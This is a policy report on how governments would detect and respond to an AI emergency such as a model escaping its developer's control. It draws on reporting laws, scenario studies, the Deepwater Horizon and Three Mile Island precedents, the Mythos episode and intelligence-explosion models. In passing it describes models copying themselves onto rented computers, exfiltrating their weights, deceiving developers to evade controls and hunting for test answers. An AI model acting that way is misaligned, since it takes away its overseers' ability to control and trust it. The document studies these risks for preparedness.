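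These practices would help a company that lost control of a model, but they do not settle who in Washington would run the government's response. The standards centre that CNAS had wanted in the lead belongs to the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently also been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' November article *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). CISA is another candidate, although the White House left it out of the task force. An August report called for CISA to lead the protection of models and data centres, according to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. CISA also has an internal plan for major cyber and infrastructure threats, which tells staff what senior officials need to know about the risks and the agency's ability to respond, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines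 internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*. The United States thus has several plausible leaders for an AI emergency, which could be nearly as bad as having none if they first have to agree on who is in charge.

Britain, by contrast, has strong general crisis machinery, but little of it deals with AI. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led a National Capabilities Assessment of all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time it had a team look for weaknesses in the results. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment is the only current British process that could prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic problem. They found no department responsible for working out what capabilities the government as a whole would need.

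The EU's rules for AI mostly place duties on companies. Under its code of practice for general-purpose models, developers define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Authorities could use those estimates to prepare. The EU also has a general arrangement for coordinating member states' decisions in a crisis, the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which it used for COVID-19. That arrangement includes no specific plan for an escaped model.

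China has come closest to including AI in its ordinary emergency system. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI services, with ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases from prevention to reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues call it the country's first attempt at a structured playbook for generative AI.

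However, the guide is addressed to companies that provide AI services, and Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards, which would cover only the first two of the four phases. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Their 2025 proposal for China also focused on measures that developers would prepare beforehand.

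Governments therefore now have some plans. They have guidance for developers and general emergency systems that could cover AI, but no public document from any of the four sets out who would order the shutdown of an escaped model, under what law, and who would carry it out.

### Reporting an incident and responding to one

Reporting duties for AI developers set deadlines for notifying the government, but they don't specify what officials should do once they receive a report. California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU code calls for a report within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

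American federal law was weaker still in July, when CNAS found that policymakers often heard of serious incidents only if companies chose to disclose them. A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require disclosure. The government would also need people who can understand the reports, and CNAS noted that the federal standards centre had about $10 million a year, compared with roughly $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute.

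The new federal guidance at least helps decide what belongs in a report. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that makes unauthorised payments counts even if it doesn't break into any system, but an agent that a hacker tricks into misbehaving doesn't, because someone instructed it. The agencies also want developers to track near-misses. The aviation industry has long learned from these, and they would give officials some experience before a serious case.

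None of this establishes when a company's problem becomes the government's. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most, so two developers might judge the same event differently. They recommend that developers write down when they will escalate and practise doing it. Delay matters because measures that would have contained a system earlier may fail once it has gained control of substantial resources. Ordinary cybersecurity tools would still be essential but might not be enough.

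Gruetzemacher goes furthest in describing what a government might do after that point, and proposes three classes of response. In the mildest, responders watch the system more closely and isolate the machines it is using. In the next, they shut down parts of the network or deny the system computing power, with other countries' help. The most drastic includes cutting electricity to critical infrastructure and accepting catastrophic harm to people to prevent something worse. He treats removing the threat as a separate step after containment.

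This would help officials write a playbook. But Gruetzemacher leaves aside how they would detect such an incident and confirm that it was real, and the case for the most drastic measures depends almost entirely on doing both. A government that cut off power to hospitals because of a false alarm would itself cause a disaster. He also notes that most work directly on this subject had appeared in the previous year, so governments have had little time to adopt any of it.

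### What governments could improvise

Gaps in a plan matter less if a competent government could fill them during the emergency. Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify the AI emergencies for which this is true. They start from Britain's influenza planning. After COVID-19, an official review recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios. Yet Britain's national risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any it rates as less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues think nobody can estimate such odds for advanced AI, so they ask which abilities a government would need across many possible emergencies.

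The researchers first collected scenarios, trying not to simply pick the ones that came to mind, which can skew planning. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities it derived from them was also weighted toward terrorism. The researchers instead took four classes of AI emergency and chose three yes-or-no features for each, which gave eight combinations per class. They looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several did. This produced a library of just under 30 scenarios.

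They then described each government capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployed models". For every scenario, a rater asks whether the capability meets a need, whether a generally competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others, each on a three-point scale. To keep these judgments consistent, the rater divides the scenario into moments and finds the earliest one when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach the target.

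The table shows the features that defined the scenarios and the gap the researchers found between the capabilities each class required and those a government could improvise.

| Class of emergency | Features that vary between scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether the AI capability is concentrated or widespread; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has been improving itself | 62% |
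| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether they have authority to use the AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval | 57% |
| AI and biology | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether they have authority; whether the capability is concentrated | 38% |
| AI and cyberattacks | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the capability is concentrated; whether the AI acts without human approval | 36% |

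In biological and cyber emergencies, governments could draw on existing institutions, such as public health agencies and cybersecurity teams, but they mostly could not for loss of control or concentration of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the researchers rated, all at once. By their reasoning, a government with 11 of those 12 might have no effective response, because the response would fail if any one were missing.

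A government would also have to decide what it wanted most. Coordination between institutions, at home and abroad, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the researchers tried. When they counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis, coordination dropped sharply and containing deployed models rose to first place. Cheap preparations, such as naming a lead agency, are therefore worth making in almost any case, but they would not stop a model.

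The numbers are tentative. The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and members of the research team rated each of those at most twice. Nobody has seen a government try most of these things, so the ratings are partly educated guesses. The number of indispensable capabilities also varied about as much within a class as between classes, so some loss-of-control emergencies may be much easier to handle than the average one. And the method assumes a generally competent government, which not every country has.

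The main contrast does, however, have independent support. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, published in late November 2026, reports that the agency had already responded to numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. The attackers moved faster and tried more routes, but they used familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, so CISA mostly recommended taking the usual security measures promptly. No agency has comparable experience with a model that has escaped on its own.

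### Plans that nobody has used

The claim that the plans are untested holds up best. Governments routinely respond to AI-driven cyberattacks, and officials have rehearsed loss-of-control scenarios, while companies have drawn up scenarios of their own, as Curi reported. But no government is publicly known to have carried out a plan against a model operating outside its developer's control. In July Hugging Face responded as a company would to an ordinary break-in, by cancelling the stolen credentials, repairing the flaws and telling law enforcement.

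That response was enough because the models were looking for test answers and nobody had to stop them from spreading. It did not test the harder parts of a plan, such as whether a developer would call the government in time or whether officials could reach the right cloud company at night. In 1988, a man who knew how to stop the worm wrote instructions within hours, but nobody knew his message had been held up until it arrived, too late to help.

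## Have governments depended on private firms' knowledge before?

Governments have often had to rely on a private company in an emergency, usually because the company owned the thing that had gone wrong. The closest precedent for an AI emergency is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP had almost all the equipment, data and engineers available to close the well, and American officials at first approved the company's plans without being able to judge them. They could overrule BP by July, but it took them weeks to reach that point.

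A government can depend on a firm to observe what is happening, to interpret it, or to act on it, and ending one kind of dependence does not end the others. Officials might have all of a company's logs but no staff who can interpret them, or they might know which machine to switch off but be unable to enter the building. In the case of the model that copied itself onto rented computers, they would probably depend on the developer to observe and interpret, and on the cloud company to act.

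### BP's well

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up from BP's Macondo well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured out of the broken pipe on the sea floor, about 5,000 feet down. On 22 May President Obama announced the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which was to find the causes and recommend reforms. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft paper by the commission's staff, draws on interviews with many of those involved and follows the attempts to close the well almost day by day.

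At first, officials could see only what the companies' underwater robots showed them. On 23 April the Coast Guard admiral in charge said publicly that the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, seemed to have sealed it. By mid-afternoon the robots had found oil leaking from the pipe.

The companies did not fully understand their own equipment either. Engineers spent nearly ten days trying to close one valve through a control panel that controlled a different one. Transocean, which owned the rig, had changed the plumbing without properly recording the change.

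The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP's work. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. A colleague thought that BP and the wider industry had ten times the agency's expertise. MMS had trouble recruiting the most talented engineers because oil companies paid much more. MMS checked BP's plans for safety hazards and compliance with its rules, but did not try to assess whether they were likely to succeed.

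The government also could not have done the work itself. When senior Interior Department officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

Early in May BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak, hoping to pipe the oil up to a ship. BP had rated the chance of success "Medium/High" in a presentation to the Interior Department's leaders, and nobody in government had checked that forecast. Methane from the well formed a slush with the seawater and clogged the dome before crews could get it into place. A BP executive later put the odds at 50 per cent at best, and outside experts told the commission's staff that the industry had widely expected the dome to fail.

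### The wrong number

The size of the leak was the most important fact officials got wrong. The first official estimate, 1,000 barrels a day, seems to have come from BP. On 28 April the government raised it to 5,000, using a rough calculation by one of its own scientists, and kept that figure for a month. The government later estimated that the well was leaking about 60,000 barrels a day in early May. Dependence on BP explains only part of the error, since the government's own first figure was also too low, at about a twelfth of its later estimate.

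BP had a reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow, because federal fines for a spill depend on the number of barrels. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to obstructing Congress over its flow estimates. Outsiders made better estimates once they could see the leak. After BP released a short video of it on 12 May, an engineer at Purdue University used the footage to estimate the flow at about 70,000 barrels a day.

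The low estimate probably spoiled BP's next attempt to stop the leak. From 26 to 28 May the company pumped heavy drilling mud into the top of the well to force the oil back down, a procedure called a "top kill". A BP vice president later told the commission's staff that it had been unlikely to work if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day. Government engineers had also modelled the operation, but with the official figure of 5,000. On the day it began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that a new government estimate, due shortly, would have a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000. The operation went ahead anyway and failed.

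BP concluded that much of the mud had escaped sideways through damaged pipe deep in the well. If so, closing the well at the top might push oil out through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. Government scientists doubted parts of this analysis but found it plausible, so BP and the government put off capping the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several of those scientists later thought that the flow had been too strong for the mud.

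The error also damaged public trust in the government. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the commission's staff, who thought the low figures had made the government look either not fully competent or not fully candid.

### How officials caught up with BP

Scientists from three national laboratories started helping BP with diagnosis in early May. On 10 May Obama told his energy secretary, the physicist Steven Chu, to form a team of advisers, and two days later the team met BP in Houston. The advisers were distinguished, but most had to learn about deepwater drilling before they could help much. They also had no formal place in the chain of command. The laboratory staff worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters and MMS on the third, and one MMS employee who was there for more than two months never dealt with the laboratory staff.

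BP gave officials data only when they asked for it, so officials had to know what to ask for. The relationship changed on the night of 28 May, after the top kill had failed. An MMS official and a Coast Guard admiral walked into a closed BP meeting and said they had a right to be there. BP's staff were surprised, because apparently nobody from the government had insisted on attending before.

From then on, the scientists questioned BP's plans and made it prepare for the worst case. By mid-June they had a formal way to request data. On 19 June the Coast Guard ordered BP to submit its decisions on containing the oil for review, and on 8 July Admiral Thad Allen required his personal approval for key steps. Allen was the first National Incident Commander, according to his own report on the spill.

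On 13 July, about two hours before BP was due to test whether a new cap could hold the well shut, engineers from Exxon and Shell raised risks that nobody had considered. Allen used the government's new authority to postpone the test for a day while other experts looked into them. BP's competitors gave officials useful independent advice, but BP thought these companies had a conflict of interest, and some officials agreed. One industry participant said that colleagues worried about their legal position and that he had rarely seen the non-public data.

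BP closed the cap on 15 July. The government's scientists had already drawn up guidelines for what to do at different pressures. A reading below 6,000 pounds per square inch would mean reopening the well within six hours, and one above 7,500 would allow the full 48-hour test. Between those pressures, the well could stay shut for 24 hours, and the first reading, just over 6,600, fell in that range.

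That evening Chu's advisers agreed that oil was leaking into the rock and that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well. BP disagreed. Another Coast Guard admiral pointed out that everyone had accepted the 24-hour rule for such a reading, and the well stayed shut overnight. Meanwhile Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, was working from a colleague's phone photo of the pressure curve. He found that the low pressure made sense without a leak if the reservoir had lost enough oil. The next morning he and BP presented their explanations, and the well never had to be reopened.

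The government's best experts had learned to overrule BP, and they nearly did so when BP was right. They had good reasons to be cautious, because a mistake could have released much of the reservoir into the Gulf. Under a rule they had written before seeing the result, they had a night to reconsider, and Hsieh had the expertise to use that time. This is an argument for agreeing on what each result of an AI test would mean before running it, and for showing the result to more than one group of experts.

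The commission's staff judged that effective oversight began in late May, about five weeks after the explosion. By then, officials had gained access to data, people who could interpret it and the power to say no to BP. But the government still could not close the well without BP, which supplied the ships, robots and engineers.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows that a government with its own experts can still be confused about what is happening. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open, and operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) knew far more about reactors than MMS knew about deep wells. But its commissioners were near Washington, telephone lines to the plant were poor, and the utility, Metropolitan Edison, had at first played down the accident.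 The NRC's chairman complained that he and the state's governor were operating "almost totally in the blind".

On 30 March a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour directly above one of the plant's vents. By coincidence, an NRC official had just calculated that a release could produce the same level on the ground. His colleagues took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation, but the NRC's chairman then told the governor it was unnecessary. Later that day the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. More than 100,000 people left the area.

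President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the plant that afternoon as his representative. Denton had a direct line to the White House and could talk to the operators in person. He became the main source of information for the governor and the press. This considerably reduced the confusion but did not end it.

The biggest scare was about a bubble of hydrogen at the top of the reactor vessel. NRC staff feared that radiation was splitting the cooling water and adding oxygen to the bubble, which could then explode within days. The public learned of this fear on Saturday night. Other nuclear experts objected that with so much hydrogen in the water, any free oxygen would recombine with it almost at once. Two senior NRC officials were still arguing about this at the local airport on Sunday, shortly before Carter arrived to visit the plant. That afternoon the NRC's staff accepted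 that there was no danger of an explosion.

Here the regulator itself produced the false alarms, because its experts had few reliable observations to work with. Everyone also missed the much worse fact that about half of the reactor's core had melted, which nobody established until years later. Even if the utility had been completely open, it could not have told the government how bad the accident was.

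An agency responding to an AI emergency could make the same kind of mistake, even with excellent researchers, if it had only second-hand reports of what a model had done. A log entry from a test might look like evidence of a real attack, just as a reading taken above a chimney looked like one taken in a street.

### What Washington learned about Mythos

In 2026 the American government had to respond to Mythos, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous to release. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The public first heard of it in late March through a leak in Fortune magazine, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) describes a call around the same time in which Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned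 the heads of several technology companies about the security of their models.

Anthropic's testers had used Mythos to find critical bugs that normally only the world's best hackers could uncover. The company decided to give the model only to a limited group of technology companies, banks and others. Before doing so, it briefed senior officials, including staff at CISA and the federal standards centre, on what Mythos could do in attack and defence, according to a company official cited in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*.

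Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Yet ten days later the Treasury itself was still trying to get access to the model.

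The government therefore learned about the danger because the company had looked for it, understood it and decided to report it. Anthropic was much more forthcoming than BP had been about the flow of oil, but a less careful or less candid company might not have run the same tests or shared the results. Washington had also weakened its own position. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) noted that on his first day in office, President Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that asked developers to evaluate their models and report on those with potential military uses.

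The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the decision. The suit was under way when Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April to ask the company for a favour.

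Many later descriptions of the mood in the White House, including Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), come from a single Wall Street Journal article on the "tussle to sway Trump on AI". A senior official called Mythos a "red flashing light", and urgent calls went on around the clock for days. Bessent worried that AI-driven cyberattacks could destabilise the banks. Since the summer, he, Wiles and others have met almost daily to discuss AI risks, and officials have studied threats to power grids and water systems with some help from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. The Journal's sources are mostly unnamed and may want to look alert, but earlier reports of the April meetings support the general picture.

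### An order, a licence and a secret framework

Officials spent the spring deciding how to get earlier access to such models. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House also drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

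Trump dropped the order on 21 May after a phone call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays a Politico story, attributes the call to industry fears that the order would be too burdensome. According to the Journal, Wiles and Bessent were surprised and angry. They later persuaded Trump to sign a reduced version, which he did on 2 June.

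How much Trump scaled back the executive order is debatable. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two versions nearly identical, and BGR found only two notable differences. But one of them was important, because it cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30. That could be enough for experienced testers. Sixteen days passed between the first meeting of Chu's team with BP and the night officials began to insist on their own role.

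Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, based on a classified test of their abilities in cyberattack and defence. Developers may then choose to give the government access, and the order bars using this scheme to create a mandatory licence. The government could therefore fail to examine a model that was dangerous for some other reason, such as its skill at improving itself.

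Ten days later the government showed that it could act forcefully without the order. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos 5 or to another new model, Fable 5. His reason, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. He relied on a 2018 export control law, as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) notes. Anthropic took both models down.

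A Commerce official testified to Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision first, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate, and in late June Commerce let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) called the whole arrangement ad hoc. According to DW, Commerce lifted the remaining controls the following week, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

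In 2010 the government did not impose a formal review on BP until June, whereas Lutnick took two commercial products off the market with one letter. But an export licence works only if the company obeys it. It would not bring back a copy of a model that had already escaped, and it let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models. Officials still needed the company's engineers to fix the problem.

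The White House had not published the order's voluntary testing framework by 10 September, CBS News reported, but companies had seen it on 4 August. According to people briefed on the framework, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and does not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it.

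Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since companies could otherwise train their models to pass. It is harder to see why the rules about who reviews a model and when should also be secret, especially from allies and from companies that may need to join later.

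Leaving out open models matters less for knowledge than it may seem, because government scientists, like anyone else, can download an open model and study it without the developer's permission. They do lose the chance to study it before everyone else can.

Two other features of the review would cause more trouble in an emergency. No single office is responsible for it, so the officials who share it could be as poorly connected as the teams on different floors in Houston. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions. During a takeoff, the most dangerous model might be one that a company uses for its own research and does not plan to release.

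### What developers have to report

Reporting laws cover some of what this framework misses. California's law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers must normally report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or sooner if lives are at immediate risk. One kind is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, though this does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. Those summaries could give officials some warning about a model that never goes on sale.

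New York's law will send reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator. In the EU, developers that follow the code of practice report to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the code, they have five days to report a serious security breach, which explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, and ten days to report a death.

All these duties still depend on the developer noticing the incident, which OpenAI was slow to do in the Hugging Face case. That break-in injured nobody, so it might not have counted as a loss of control under California's definition even if OpenAI had noticed it immediately.

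### Evaluators inside the companies

In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

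Evaluators inside a company could see models that it uses only internally and ask questions before anything went wrong. The nuclear industry offers some support for this idea. The NRC had begun to station inspectors at power plants shortly before Three Mile Island, and afterwards put them at every site. But MMS had officials in BP's and Transocean's operations centres from the start, and they described themselves as observers. Their presence helped little until the government also had the authority to insist on answers and people who could challenge the engineers.

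Outside evaluators also need to be able to share their findings. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data this autumn, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Withholding such details can be reasonable because they might help competitors or speed up dangerous research. A law could let a company keep them from the public but require it to show them to the government.

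Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. The charge deserves serious attention because a large company can afford evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a small one, and rules that a leading company helps to write may protect its lead. But the plan would also let outsiders inspect Anthropic and let the government stop its training runs. Legislators could reduce the risk of capture by applying the duties only to the most capable models and having the government, not the companies, choose and pay the evaluators.

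### What would be new in an AI emergency

The American government is probably better prepared to judge a frontier model than MMS was to judge a deepwater well. The NSA can test a model's hacking skills, and the Commerce Department already has testing agreements with several developers. Rival companies could also help, as Exxon and Shell did, since their researchers build similar systems. But they would have the same conflict of interest, and the developer might be very reluctant to give competitors the data they would need. The government is also likely to struggle to hire good researchers, because AI companies can outbid it as oil companies did.

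Hiring would not solve the harder problem that officials who know as much as the developer may still not know enough. Hsieh could explain a puzzling pressure reading because scientists understood how oil reservoirs behave. Nobody understands a model's weights that well, not even the people who trained it. At Three Mile Island, too, neither the utility nor the regulator understood the state of the reactor, but engineers knew the reactor's design well.

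In an AI emergency, the firm's interests might also conflict with the government's. BP understated the leak, but it wanted the ruptured Macondo well closed as much as the government did. A dangerous model may be its developer's most valuable product, and the company may rely on it to do research or even to investigate the emergency. If officials want it switched off, the developer stands to lose far more than BP did by capping the well, and its employees would know this when deciding how to describe the danger. They would not necessarily conceal it. Anthropic, for example, gave up sales by restricting Mythos and told the government why. Still, officials should expect developers to disagree with them about switching a model off, and should not rely on the company's account alone.

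The difference in time weakens the precedent most. Oil leaked at a fairly steady rate for 87 days, so a scientist who understood the well in June could still be useful in July. Three Mile Island is closer to the pace of a takeoff emergency, because the worst confusion ended within five days. The government never caught up with events in that time, and it got through the crisis partly because the danger it feared most did not exist.

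Governments can do much of the catching up before an emergency. In 2010, officials had to find scientists, teach them the engineering, learn which data to ask for and establish that BP had to provide it, while oil was flowing. An AI agency could do this work early, on models that companies are already using. It could not prepare in the same way for a model only a few days old, whose developer might still be finding out what it could do.

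## Could AI capabilities jump within days?

At the present pace, AI capabilities improve by a few per cent a week, so a government is unlikely to see them double within days. But it could learn in a day that they are several times greater than it had thought. People who warn of a jump may mean either of these or a third possibility, and each calls for different preparations.

In a capability jump, AI systems get much better in a short time. In a disclosure jump, outsiders suddenly learn of an ability that a model already had. In an impact jump, a known ability suddenly has large effects, perhaps because someone runs many more copies of a model or connects it to more important machines.

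Officials may find it hard to tell why a model suddenly seems more capable. Suppose the model that copied itself onto rented computers is breaking into far more machines on Friday than anyone expected on Monday. It may have improved during the week, in which case officials have to plan for something stronger than what they just measured. The developer may have known what the model could do and did not disclose it, in which case officials need the rest of its test results. Or the model may have reached a network with weak passwords, in which case someone has to secure the network.

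### How progress could feed on itself

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed every human at such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good did not ask whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last. A machine twice as good at research will still make slower progress if the next improvement takes ten times as much work. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, modelled this for AI software, the algorithms that determine how much capability a developer gets from a given set of chips. The results depend heavily on the returns to research, r, which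 is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate of the software level S is then proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage. If r is less than 1, growth slows, even though AI keeps getting better at research.

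Davidson and Houlden's best guess for r was about 1.2, but they thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible. They gave a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the evaluator METR, mentions economic models in which many years of progress happen within months.

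Even if growth accelerates, it may be a long time before each doubling takes only days. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes 100 days. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before, so the next two take 89 and 79 days. At that rate, it takes more than two years for the doubling time to fall to a week. If r is 2, it takes about ten and a half months.

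The starting pace matters as much as r. If the last step of automation suddenly made research eight times faster, the first doubling would take 12 or 13 days. With r at 1.2, the doubling time would fall to a week after about another 50 days. This is the most plausible route to a capability jump within days, and it requires automation to arrive abruptly. If AI takes over research gradually, the developer should see its progress speed up for months beforehand.

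### What could slow it down

AI research needs computing power to test ideas as well as people or AI systems to think of them, and building more data centres takes much longer than copying an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the effect of this constraint using a simple model in which capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and on "compute multipliers", the better algorithms that get more from each chip. If computing power grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast.

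The multipliers depend on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, tripling the multipliers' rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Cotra gave a range of 4 to 9 times the labour because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra thought labour might by now have to increase about tenfold just to keep overall progress at twice its old pace.

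The same assumptions change the condition for an explosion. If r describes the effect of labour and computing power growing together, but only labour can grow, r must be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Estimates of r therefore depend on how much past progress researchers credit to better-equipped laboratories.

Experiments also take time. If a training run lasts two months, researchers must wait two months for the result, however quickly they think. Better algorithms shorten the runs, and researchers can avoid some of the wait by running smaller experiments, but these do not always predict the results of large ones.

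In Cotra's model, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but some bottlenecks may be stricter. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, about how much AI helps Anthropic's staff, a reader pointed out that if half of the staff's time goes on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs its share of that work, even free and instant coding could at most double output. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but expected overall progress to lag behind those figures because research has many potential bottlenecks.

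Nobody outside the companies can say how tight the bottlenecks are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's recent work at Anthropic to mean that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. But he noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### How fast AI is improving now

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent.

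The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 110 days.

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

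A steady doubling time does not show whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR investigated this question at Anthropic from August to October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

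The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

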